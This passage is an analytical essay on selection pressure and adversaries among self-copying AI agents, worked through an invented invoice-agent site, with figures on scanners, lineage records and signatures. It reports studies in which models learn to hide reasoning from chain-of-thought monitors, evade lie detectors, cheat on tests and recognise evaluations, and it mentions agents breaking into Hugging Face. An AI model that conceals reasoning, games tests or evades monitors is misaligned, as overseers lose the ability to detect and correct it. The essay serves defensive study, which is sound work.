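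The strength of selection for evasion depends on how much more likely an evasive copy is to survive the scanner than an ordinary one. Here, it is fifty times as likely. If the scanner caught only 50% of ordinary copies and 25% of evasive ones, an evasive copy would be only one and a half times as likely to survive. Better removal of ordinary agents therefore increases the advantage of evasion. The rule from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research that imperfect control selects most strongly for escape is right in this respect. A weak scanner would still be worse for the company, because the ordinary agents would then multiply fivefold too.

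The example assumes that an evasive agent is already present, that the scanner never improves, that evasion has no drawbacks for an agent, and that the site has room for any number of agents. The outcome could reverse if evasion had a drawback. For example, if the evasive wording made an agent so slow that customers copied it fewer than two times, it would leave fewer than one surviving copy on average, and its line would die out. The company is unlikely to get rid of the evasive agents by luck, because the scanner would remove all ten of the first one's copies only about once in a thousand tries.

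Antibiotics have the same effect on bacteria. A drug kills the susceptible ones, and any resistant ones survive to cause the next infection. Cadotte adds the example of chemotherapy, which can shrink a tumour while drug-tolerant cells survive and later cause a relapse.

Only some of the methods people use against resistance carry over to software. Farmers who grow maize that makes its own insecticide often plant patches of ordinary maize nearby. Susceptible insects survive there and mate with resistant ones, and many of their offspring are susceptible. This doesn't work for agents because they don't mate, so an evasive agent's copies are normally as evasive as it is. Avoiding unnecessary use does carry over, because a scanner that runs only where it is needed gives evasive agents an advantage in fewer places. Treating a patient with several drugs at once also has a close equivalent, although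 it depends on how often new variants arise.

### Limiting and recording inheritance

An animal's skin cells may divide many times, but their mutations don't reach the animal's offspring, which come from a separate line of cells. Cadotte uses this separation to distinguish limiting how much a lineage grows from limiting what it can pass on.

A company could apply the distinction by keeping an approved master copy of each agent. It could start a thousand copies for a busy week, let them adapt to their work, then delete them and make the next batch from the master. This would remove any shortcuts the copies had picked up, but also useful lessons, such as a list of suppliers who send duplicate bills, unless somebody checked the list and added it to the master.

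Selection could still act within the week if the working copies made copies of their own. Cancer cells evolve in a similar way, within one body, and can kill it without passing anything to its offspring. A population that copies itself every hour goes through 168 generations in a week, so the company would need to prevent the working copies from copying themselves or replace them much more often.

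When the company deletes copies, it also has to delete everything they learned. Lin and colleagues found that a self-modifying agent can keep a malicious instruction after its session ends, so the company would have to restore the agent's memory, weights and tools from the master copy.

A company that wants its agents to inherit traits from earlier ones can at least record what is passed on. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of system prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merges, deployment settings and the reward models that score outputs during training. These records let the company find the descendants of a faulty agent, though they don't stop a harmful trait from spreading.

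Signatures make such records enforceable. A digital signature is a short code that shows who approved a file and no longer matches if anyone changes the file. If the site ran only signed agents, a customer who deleted the confirmation step would have to submit the new version for approval. If the company later found a fault in an agent, it could revoke the signatures on every agent descended from it, and the site would refuse to run them.

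The records have to track individual parts as well as whole agents, because parts such as the line about known suppliers can pass from one lineage to another. A fault in one parent of a merged model may or may not have survived the merge. Revoking every agent that contains a suspect part would be safest but might shut down many harmless ones.

### Limiting variation and recombination

Reviewers could approve every change to an agent separately, as many software companies do with code. Even careful review may miss a danger that takes more than one change to appear. In an example of Cadotte's, with locations added here, agents may copy themselves on servers 0 and 1 but must never reach server 2. Under the original rule, each agent places its copy on its own server. A permitted change makes agents on server 0 send their copies to server 1. A second change, possible only after the first, makes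 agents on server 1 send their copies to server 2. An evaluator who tested the original rule and every rule one change away from it would find nothing wrong.

Testing two changes ahead would catch this case, but a longer chain would need more testing. Cadotte proposes finding a property that every permitted change preserves. For example, if no agent can edit the list of allowed servers, an agent's copies stay on those servers however many changes occur. The list must be kept outside the agent, because an agent that can redesign itself may also be able to alter its own safety checks, as Lin and colleagues warn.

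Limiting variation also makes an evasive agent less likely to appear at all. Suppose one copy in a million has a change that lets it evade the scanner. The million ordinary agents in the removal example make ten million copies in the first generation, so about ten evasive variants would arise even if the site had started with none. The company could reduce that number by slowing copying before it turned on the scanner.

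It could also add a second barrier that works differently, such as a monitor that removes agents whose payments look suspicious. Suppose evading the monitor also takes a one-in-a-million change, unrelated to the change that evades the scanner. Both changes will then arise together in about one in a trillion copies. Under the scanner alone, the ordinary agents make about 11 million copies before they die out, so the chance that any of them evades both barriers is about one in 90,000.

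Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for the same reason. Barriers introduced one after another lose most of this advantage. If the company used only the scanner until evasive agents had grown back to a million, and then added the monitor, those agents would make ten million copies in the next generation, and about ten of those copies would also evade the monitor. The one-in-a-trillion figure also assumes that no single change defeats both barriers, which would be doubtful if the same language model ran both.

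Recombination can join the two traits even if they arose in separate lineages, much as bacteria acquire resistance genes from one another. If a site uses both the scanner and the monitor from the start, this may not help evasive agents much, because each barrier removes most agents that evade only the other, leaving few to recombine.

The danger comes from sites that use only one barrier. Suppose one agent in a thousand on a neighbouring site has a prompt that evades the scanner, and one in a thousand on another site has a tool that evades the monitor. If customers build new agents by combining a random prompt from the first site with a random tool from the second, one new agent in a million will evade both barriers, rather than one in a trillion. Reviewing adapters, merges and borrowed tools, as Müller and colleagues recommend, is therefore most useful for parts from less protected sites.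 Reviewers should test the finished combination as well as its parts.

### Changing what is rewarded

Customers like quick invoice agents because approving forty payments a week is tiresome, and removing those agents doesn't change that. The company could instead let owners approve all forty payments on one screen. It could also change its ranking program to score agents higher for stopping forged invoices. If customers then preferred careful agents, quick ones would become less common without anyone deleting them, and evading a scanner wouldn't help them.

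This kind of defence can be slow. In the earlier example of the site with careful, quick and reckless agents, careful agents left 1.0 copies a month and quick ones 1.5, and after ten months 85% of the agents were quick. Suppose the new approval screen raises the figure for careful agents to 1.6. Quick agents would still make up more than half the site for over two years. If the company also removed half of all quick agents each month, they would fall below half in about three months. Removal would still give evasive quick agents some advantage, but even one that evaded every scan would leave only 1.5 copies a month, against 1.6 for careful agents. Once the rewards have changed, the company can therefore use removal with much less risk of breeding agents that evade it.

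The routine deception tests that Müller and colleagues propose also change rewards, by making deceptive variants less successful. If deceptive agents leave an average of 1.5 copies and honest ones 1.0, and any agent that fails a test leaves none, the tests have to catch more than a third of the deceptive agents to give honest ones the advantage. But the tests can select for evasion, as Ofria's test did among digital organisms. The company could make evasion harder by slipping many kinds of forged invoices into ordinary work.

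### Why testing single agents is insufficient

Most safety tests examine one system before release. In the single-author preprint *Evolutionary AI Control*, independent researcher Cadotte argues that an agent can pass every such test and still give rise to a population that exceeds a safety limit. The evidence consists of mathematical proofs and simulations of simple models, with no experiments on actual AI agents, though a few of the results can be checked with arithmetic alone.

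Suppose a company starts with 100 agents that it allows to copy themselves. In each generation, every authorised agent leaves two authorised copies and leaks an average of 0.01 unauthorised ones, which run outside the company's controls. Monitoring removes so many of the unauthorised copies that each leaves an average of only 0.5 successors, so any one unauthorised lineage soon dies out. A test of an unauthorised agent would suggest that the company had the problem under control.

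Let H₀ be the starting number of authorised agents, a the number of authorised copies each leaves, c the number of unauthorised copies each leaks, and b the number of successors an unauthorised agent leaves. Starting with no unauthorised agents, the expected number after t generations is

U = H₀c(aᵗ − bᵗ) / (a − b)

With these figures, U after ten generations is 1 × (2¹⁰ − 0.5¹⁰) / 1.5, or about 683. It then roughly doubles every generation, because the authorised population keeps producing new leaks faster than the old ones die out. The company can put other values into the formula to see where it should intervene.

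| Change to the example | Unauthorised agents after ten generations |
|---|---|
| None | 683 |
| Unauthorised agents leave no successors at all | 512 |
| The leak falls from 1% to 0.5% | 341 |
| The authorised population stays at 100 | 2 |

Halving the leak rate helps more than perfect containment after an escape, and stopping growth helps far more than either. The model assumes that leak and removal rates stay constant and that neither population reaches a size limit. A real company might tighten its controls as it grew, but it would have to halve the leak rate every generation just to keep the number of new escapes constant.

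Selection can also make a correct test result out of date. In another of Cadotte's examples, 90% of agents leak with a probability of 1% and the other 10% leak with a probability of 51%, for an average of 6%. The safety limit is 11%. If the leakier agents leave twice as many copies, the average rises to about 10% after one generation and 16% after two. As with the two invoice prompts, no individual agent has changed. Cadotte derives how long the original result remains valid:

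t = ln(limit odds / present odds) / ln(relative fitness)

The odds are the ratio of leaky agents to the others. They are 1 to 9 now and would be 1 to 4 at the limit, so t is ln 2.25 / ln 2, or about 1.2 generations. If the leaky agents left only 10% more copies than the others, the test result would hold for eight generations. An evaluator could use this calculation to give a test result an expiry date, but would need to know how fast the riskier variant spreads.

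Agents can also help each other reproduce. One kind might have login details that another needs, while the second has spare computing capacity. In Cadotte's simulation of two such kinds, each agent had a 75% chance of leaving one successor by itself and could leave another if it met an agent of the other kind. Either kind alone fell from 256 agents to about eight on average after twelve generations. When the two kinds were together, both grew in all 32 runs, to about 5,000 on average. When Cadotte kept them together but switched off the help, neither grew in any run.

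Even a test of both kinds together could miss this if it were too small. Under the simulation's rules, an agent leaves more than one successor on average only when there are more than 128 agents of the other kind, so a cautious trial with fifty of each would show both declining.

Changing the rules can be risky as well. A company might rotate its defences to keep agents from adapting to any one of them, as some hospitals have rotated antibiotics. Cadotte describes two rules that each wipe out a population within two generations if kept in force. Under one, only agents in pool 1 can reproduce, and each leaves two successors in pool 2. The other rule swaps the pools. If the operators keep either rule, the successors land where they can't reproduce. But if they alternate the rules every generation, the successors can always reproduce, and one agent that starts in the right pool becomes about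 a trillion after forty generations.

This requires unlucky timing. When Cadotte tried twenty random schedules, the population died out under all of them. Cadotte also proves that, for a related pair of rules, the population dwindles away if the operators keep each rule in force for at least two generations. The example shows that testing each defence separately can't establish that rotating them is safe, but it doesn't show that rotation usually fails.

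### What a guarantee for a population requires

Cadotte also gives conditions under which a developer can guarantee a limit on harm from a whole population. In one example, a service starts with 100 coding agents, each of which makes one attempt to create a successor and then leaves. An attempt produces an authorised successor at most 75% of the time, so the service can expect no more than 100 + 75 + 56 + …, or 400, attempts in total. Some attempts produce an unauthorised successor, which the service isolates before it can reproduce. This isolation takes at most 0.05 units of work per attempt on average, so the expected total is at most 20 units, however the operators switch between the permitted rules.

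With an average of 20 units, a run could still need 200 or more, though the probability of that is at most 10%. The bound also holds only if the population dies out. If the service added just one new agent per generation, the expected work would keep growing for as long as the service ran. Most companies want their agents to stay in use or multiply, so they could use Cadotte's method to limit harm only over a fixed period, such as the next year.

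A limit on unauthorised copies also does not cover harm from authorised ones. The quick invoice agents broke no rule about copying but still paid forged bills. Cadotte therefore asks developers to specify separately which human outcomes they want to protect, and to show how the population affects those outcomes. On the invoice site, that would mean measuring customers' losses as well as counting agents.

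Some of this checking may be impossible in general. Cadotte cites Gumbau Mezquita's proof that, for certain kinds of self-rewriting system, no procedure can recognise every safe case without sometimes approving an unsafe one. Developers can avoid this problem by restricting what agents may change until the possible descendants are simple enough to check. The guarantee covers a real system only if the restrictions hold and the model includes every way its agents can change or copy themselves.

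### Copies outside anyone's control

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says that central human control over AI reproduction needs to be "absolute and complete". Nobody can have such control over models whose weights are already public, and revoking a signature has no effect on a computer that doesn't check signatures. The demand could therefore apply, at most, to unreleased models.

Incomplete control can still keep a population small if every variant leaves fewer than one successor on average. Agents need servers, electricity and accounts, and according to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues acknowledge that people still maintain AI. Cloud companies could refuse to run unsigned agents, and banks could refuse to connect to them, without needing to control the model files. People who own suitable computers could still run what they liked, so some new uncontrolled agents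 would always appear.

Suppose 100 such agents appear every month and each leaves 0.5 successors the following month. Their number levels off at 100 / (1 − 0.5), or 200. If each leaves 0.99 successors, the number levels off at 10,000, and if each leaves one or more, it grows without limit. Cadotte compares such arrivals to a virus that spreads poorly among people but keeps jumping to them from animals, which gives it repeated chances to adapt. If one copy in a million carries a change that lets it spread freely, the 200 agents, which make 100 copies a month, will produce such a copy about every 800 years, and the 10,000 agents will produce one about every eight years.

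## Where the two sets of defences conflict, and how to choose

Several defences work against both selection and an adversary, so a company can adopt them before it knows which one it faces. For example, cloud companies and banks that refuse to deal with unsigned agents would slow the spread of uncontrolled copies and also hinder thieves.

### Measures that serve both

The bank's limit stops any variant from losing more than £500 a day, so the average daily loss can't exceed £500 either, whatever mixture of agents selection produces. The limit therefore holds under all three formulas for chance, selection and an adversary. It also doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad agent, so a variant can't evade it by looking harmless.

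OpenAI tightened permissions after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company reduced standing privileges, which a program holds even when its task doesn't need them, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. A shared service gives an intruder a way in and can also let one agent pick up text or tools from another. Records of copying would not show this form of inheritance.

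Rana and Singh's conditions for releasing evolvable systems include signed, revocable agents and independent logs, but a security engineer with no interest in evolution would also ask for both. If the invoice company revokes the signature on the thief's agent and its descendants, it also stops the copies that honest customers made without noticing his extra line. Logs are useful only if agents can't edit them, so OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of agents' work, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Watching the agents also costs money. Help Net Security gives an estimate that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

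### Removing or retraining whatever a detector catches

If the scanner catches the thief's agent, the company should delete it that day. But deleting every agent the scanner catches also favours the harmful agents it misses. Someone worried mainly about selection would rather use the scanner as an alarm, find out why customers want the harmful agents, and change that. Developers face the same choice when they retrain a model against a detector, but the risk of favouring what the detector misses is greater because training can try far more variations than customers can.

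Developers look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising those signs can teach the model to conceal the misbehaviour. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises similar later findings. McCarthy and colleagues penalised particular strings of text, and the models began to encode their reasoning. Haskins and colleagues did no more than train models on documents describing a monitor, and the models still learned to leave their misbehaviour out of what they wrote.

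Training with a detector doesn't always produce concealment. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a detector that looks for lies in a language model's internal activity and used it to help score the answers on which they trained small models. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share c of lies, a lie earns on average

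2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c

This is less than 1 if c is above one third, so honesty earns more on average even with a mediocre detector. But a model that finds a kind of lie the detector misses earns 2 every time it tells one.

Some models that generated their own answers during training found lies that the detector missed, and came to deceive in more than 85% of their answers. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour. Models that learned from a fixed set of answers lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. In evolutionary terms, a fixed set of answers limits variation, and a better detector leaves fewer evasive variants to reward. The experiment counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted information the model had been given.

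Developers may also be able to undo some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a coding model that they had trained to cheat on tests while evading a monitor. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and a monitor reading its chain of thought caught only 1.4% of the cheating. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its final output easier to predict than its other attempts at the same problem did. To discourage it from meeting this goal by inventing a private code, they also penalised it for changing which output followed from a given piece of reasoning. They did not use the monitor's verdicts in this training, so the model got no hints about how to evade the monitor.

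Afterwards, the model cheated on 26.6% of problems. The monitor caught 37.4% of that cheating, and its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of problems to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. This is encouraging, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating, and the model was small.

OpenAI tries to avoid the problem by keeping detectors out of training. Under its September 2026 guidelines, the automated graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should not have access to the chain of thought. OpenAI already had such a policy and had accidentally broken it. Its paper *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had access to the reasoning during some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.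 OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does. Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing about 8% of the reasoning in its training of three recent models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with OpenAI. But it points out that a model might have learned to stop mentioning a rare, alarming goal without visibly changing its overall monitorability score. It also warns against concentrating on this one mistake, because training on a model's outputs can change its reasoning even if no grader reads the reasoning. Developers also sometimes train new models on old models' outputs, so concealment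 could pass from one model to the next.

A detector can also fail when the model is not evading it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines lie detectors trained on examples where the task always called for the true answer. Such a detector may have learned to recognise the expected answer rather than the true one, so it fails when a task calls for a lie. Retraining the model would be the wrong response.

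Current models don't seem very good at hiding their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which researchers told models to follow rules while reasoning, such as never using the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such rules 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest rate in the study, 36.1%. So many models are more likely to hide their reasoning because of training than because they planned to, which favours the cautious approach to retraining.

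A company that has to remove something immediately should look for a feature that is hard to change. The thief can easily reword his agent, but he needs the money to reach an account he controls, so if the company blocks agents that pay that account, he has to open another one. Customers' shortcuts don't depend on such an account, so for these the company should rely more on the approval screen and the ranking.

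### Reusing the same tests

A company needs a fixed test to tell whether this year's agents are better than last year's. OpenAI has published its monitorability tests and applied them to older models for this reason. Old tests also help against attackers, who may well try old attacks first.

Repeated use makes a test less informative even if nobody cheats. Suppose twenty customers submit versions of the invoice agent, and each version would catch 80% of forged invoices in the long run. The company tests them all on the same 100 forgeries and promotes the best. The scores will typically vary by about four points either way through luck, and the winner will score about 87%. Copies of the winner will score 87% again on the same forgeries, because they inherit whatever suited it to them. On a hundred new forgeries, the copies would score about 80%.

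*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that a test can exert selection pressure on systems even if developers never train on it. For example, developers may use the result to decide whether to abandon a training run, and over many such decisions they keep systems that happen to do well on the test.

Systems that recognise tests make the conflict worse. OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario it is given. Its September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds at which they block a run. Such a threshold is sensible against a model that plans to behave well only when watched. But it could also favour models that recognise tests without saying so in their chain of thought, and OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible there.

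The company can keep its old test for comparisons and base its decisions on new forgeries that have never affected which agents it kept. It will have to pay someone to write these forgeries. The difference between the two scores, seven points in this example, roughly measures how far the agents have adapted to the old test.

### One standard agent or many designs

If every customer uses the same approved agent, the company can inspect it thoroughly and fix a fault once for everyone. There are also no variants for selection to favour until somebody edits the agent. However, a thief who finds one successful attack can use it against every business on the site.

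Suppose an attacker has to spend £5,000 to find a weakness and can take £20 from each victim before the company stops him. If 1,000 businesses use the same agent, he makes a profit of £15,000. If they use ten unrelated designs in equal numbers, each weakness brings him only £2,000, so he loses money and will probably go elsewhere. Using several designs protects the businesses only if the designs have different weaknesses. The attack on the Go program KataGo also beat two other programs, so programs by different authors can share a weakness.

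Selection can also undo the variety. If each copy of one of the ten designs leaves 1.5 copies a month and each copy of the others leaves 1.0, that design makes up more than half the agents on the site after six months and over 90% after eleven. The company would then have all the disadvantages of a standard agent without having chosen or inspected it. To keep the variety, it would have to cap each design's share, which means refusing customers the agent they prefer.

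The conflict is less severe for detectors, because customers don't choose or copy them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) recommends separate detectors for different kinds of deception. In its tests, differences in the subject and structure of the facts used to train a detector explained only 2.5% of the variation in performance, so ten detectors trained on ten subjects might all miss the same lies. On the invoice site, the sensible combination is probably a few well-inspected agents behind several detectors that work in different ways.

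### Central control over copying

The company can slow evolution by approving and signing every agent itself. But anyone who steals its signing key can send a malicious update to every customer. With 1,000 agents, each limited by the bank to £500 a day, the thief could take £500,000 on the first day.

If there is a 1% chance of this £500,000 loss in a year, the expected loss is £5,000 a year. Uncontrolled copying costs more on average. In the earlier example with careful, quick and reckless agents, the average loss per agent rose from £2.80 to £8.70 a month over ten months, an extra £5,900 a month for every 1,000 agents. A company that compares averages will therefore centralise, but one that couldn't survive losing £500,000 might reasonably refuse.

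The company can get most of the benefit with a much smaller target by requiring signatures from two employees who keep their keys on separate systems. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen and the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both is one in 10,000. The company could also send each update to only ten businesses on the first day, which would limit that day's loss to £5,000 if someone noticed in time. Slower updates would delay urgent repairs, but the company could still revoke an agent everywhere at once, because revocation only stops the agent. A thief who could revoke agents could shut down the whole site and hurt the business, but he couldn't use that power to take anyone's money.

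### Deterrence and what it gives away

A threat deters a thief only if he knows about it, so the company has to publish some of what it checks and what happens to the people it catches. Threats can also influence customers, but not prompts. If hundreds of customers caused the harm by saving time, the company wastes any money it spends looking for a culprit.

Language models complicate this because they may also read warnings written for people. Haskins and colleagues found that training on descriptions of a monitor was enough to teach models concealment. In the study The Decoder describes, telling models about monitoring raised their control over their reasoning by up to four percentage points. An announcement that deters a human thief could therefore make a model slightly harder to monitor.

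Researchers can test whether threats work on a model at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving models contrasting beliefs about what earns reward and checking whether their behaviour changes to match. A model whose behaviour does change could in principle be deterred, but it might also try to fool whoever hands out the rewards, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did when they spent days investigating a check that didn't exist. Deterrence is therefore safest where the model can't influence the evidence, for example where the bank's own records show what it paid.

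The company can announce the penalties and the general kinds of checks, while keeping the test cases private and changing them often. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, since the company still assumes the thief knows how the checks work.

### What current laws and frameworks assess

Existing rules mostly address particular models and uses. Rana and Singh, citing the EU AI Act and the American NIST framework, say that many governance frameworks focus on intended use, capability, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. They consider all of these necessary, but think such frameworks don't by themselves identify when a single system has become a population of lasting, modifiable agents that selection can act on.

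The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", and its recitals, which explain the law, mention models that copy themselves. That covers part of the ecosystem scenario but not the invoice site, where the agents may all call the same unchanged model while customers copy and edit the prompts around it.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and EU law. The framework adopts the legal categories, so it applies to "covered models", which include those OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI's broader Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, for instance for cyberattacks. That framework is changing, and OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls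 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also identifies levels of capability at which a frontier model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The September 2025 version described an exploratory approach to misalignment that looks for models able to reason well enough to undermine human control. This approach treats the model as a possible adversary. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, says the company has since merged misalignment with the risks of AI doing AI research, and that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

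In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes his team's attempt at a structured argument that the risk from a misaligned model is low. The team wrote a few pages on each of nine ways harm might occur, and argued from the evidence that each was unlikely. The argument could include a tenth, in which customers' modifications spread after release, but evidence about the original model would be of little help in judging how likely it is.

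Some recent practice comes closer to addressing the selection model's concerns. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, and its guidelines include not rewarding models for cheating. The guidelines cover only training, so they don't apply to agents that customers modify later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that teams of its strongest models try to escape its test environments and to contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests agents acting together, but not what happens over generations of copying.

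Outside assessors will also look at incentives. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research agreed in November 2026 to assess several claims about OpenAI's models, including that training did not give them an incentive for subversion. That claim concerns what training selects for, even though only one company controls the training and no customer has copied anything yet.

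A company running a site like the invoice site therefore can't assume the supplier's assessment of the model covers its agents. It has to decide for itself which threat model to use.

### Choosing a threat model

The company should first ask whether anyone copies agents along with their differences. If every customer gets a fresh agent from the same master and all changes disappear afterwards, the effects of selection can't accumulate, and the company can concentrate on accidents and attackers. Partial copies count too, so a site that forbids copying agents but lets customers share memory files still has inheritance.

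If agents do pass on their differences, what the company can change depends on who controls the copying. If the company makes all the copies, it can change its own selection criteria. If customers make them, it has to change what customers find useful or what the ranking promotes. If agents copy themselves, the priority is to stop the copying by cutting off something they need, such as computing power or access to a bank, before studying which variants do best.

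The company should then ask whether anybody gains from the harm itself. The customer who removed the confirmation step saved time and would have been just as happy if no forged invoice had arrived, whereas the thief gains only because his victims lose. If somebody could gain from the harm, the company should plan for the worst attack that realistic access and budget would allow, even if it has no evidence of an attack yet. The same applies to an AI system with aims of its own, although what it gains may not be money.

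When these answers leave the cause of a particular loss unclear, it helps to watch how the threat responds to a defence. The company could announce a new check a month before switching it on. Accidental faults should continue at the same rate. Quick agents should keep spreading until the check starts to remove them, unless customers act on the announcement. A thief may rewrite his agent or leave during that month. If behaviour changes before the check starts, somebody or something has anticipated it, but this alone doesn't show hostility, since honest customers may also respond to the announcement.

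Once the check is running, lineage records can help distinguish selection from deliberate evasion. Evasive agents favoured by selection should mostly descend from variants that were already on the site. A new design that evades the check on its first day, with no failed relatives, looks more like the work of someone who studied the check.

The answers may well point to both threat models. If so, the company shouldn't average them, because each covers a loss that the other leaves out. It should ask how each proposed defence would affect the worst loss now and the mixture of agents over the next year.

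### What the wrong choice costs the invoice site

Suppose the site always has 1,000 agents, and the company finds three problems that each cost customers £1,000 a month. The problems look equally serious in the company's accounts.

- Twenty agents have an accidental fault that makes them pay some bills twice, at a cost of £50 a month each. The fault isn't spreading.
- A hundred quick agents skip confirmation and lose £10 a month each to forged invoices. They leave 1.5 copies a month, while other agents leave 1.0.
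- A thief's agent takes £500 a month from each of two businesses. He is testing whether anyone notices, and will email the agent to 48 more if nobody does.

The right responses are to correct the faulty agents, to make careful agents more convenient, and to block the thief's agent and his bank account. The table shows what happens if the company mistakes one kind of problem for another. All the figures are invented.

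| Actual cause | Mistaken for | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Selection | Review all 400 edits a month, at £15 each | Spends £72,000 a year to prevent a loss of £12,000 |
| Accident | Attack | Close one customer's account and delete her agent | The other 19 agents still lose £950 a month |
| Selection | Accident | Repay victims and budget £1,000 a month | Losses reach about £61,000 in the first year, against a budget of £12,000 |
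| Selection | Attack | Close the first author's account and delete her agent | Delays the spread of quick agents by less than a day |
| Attack | Accident | Repay victims and budget £1,000 a month | Losses rise to £25,000 a month |
| Attack | Selection | Rank careful agents higher and wait | Losses still rise to £25,000 a month, because he emails his victims directly |

Mistaking an attack for anything else is the most expensive error here only if the thief finds 48 more victims. If the bank limited each agent to £20 a month in payments to new accounts, he would take at most £1,000 a month from 50 victims, and the spread of quick agents would be the larger problem by the third month.

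The company may not have time to work all this out before acting. It could start by letting agents pay only suppliers that the owner has approved. This would stop the thief's payments to himself and most payments on forged invoices, whichever agents customers later copied. It wouldn't stop the double payments, which go to real suppliers, but a simple check for repeated invoice numbers would catch most of those.
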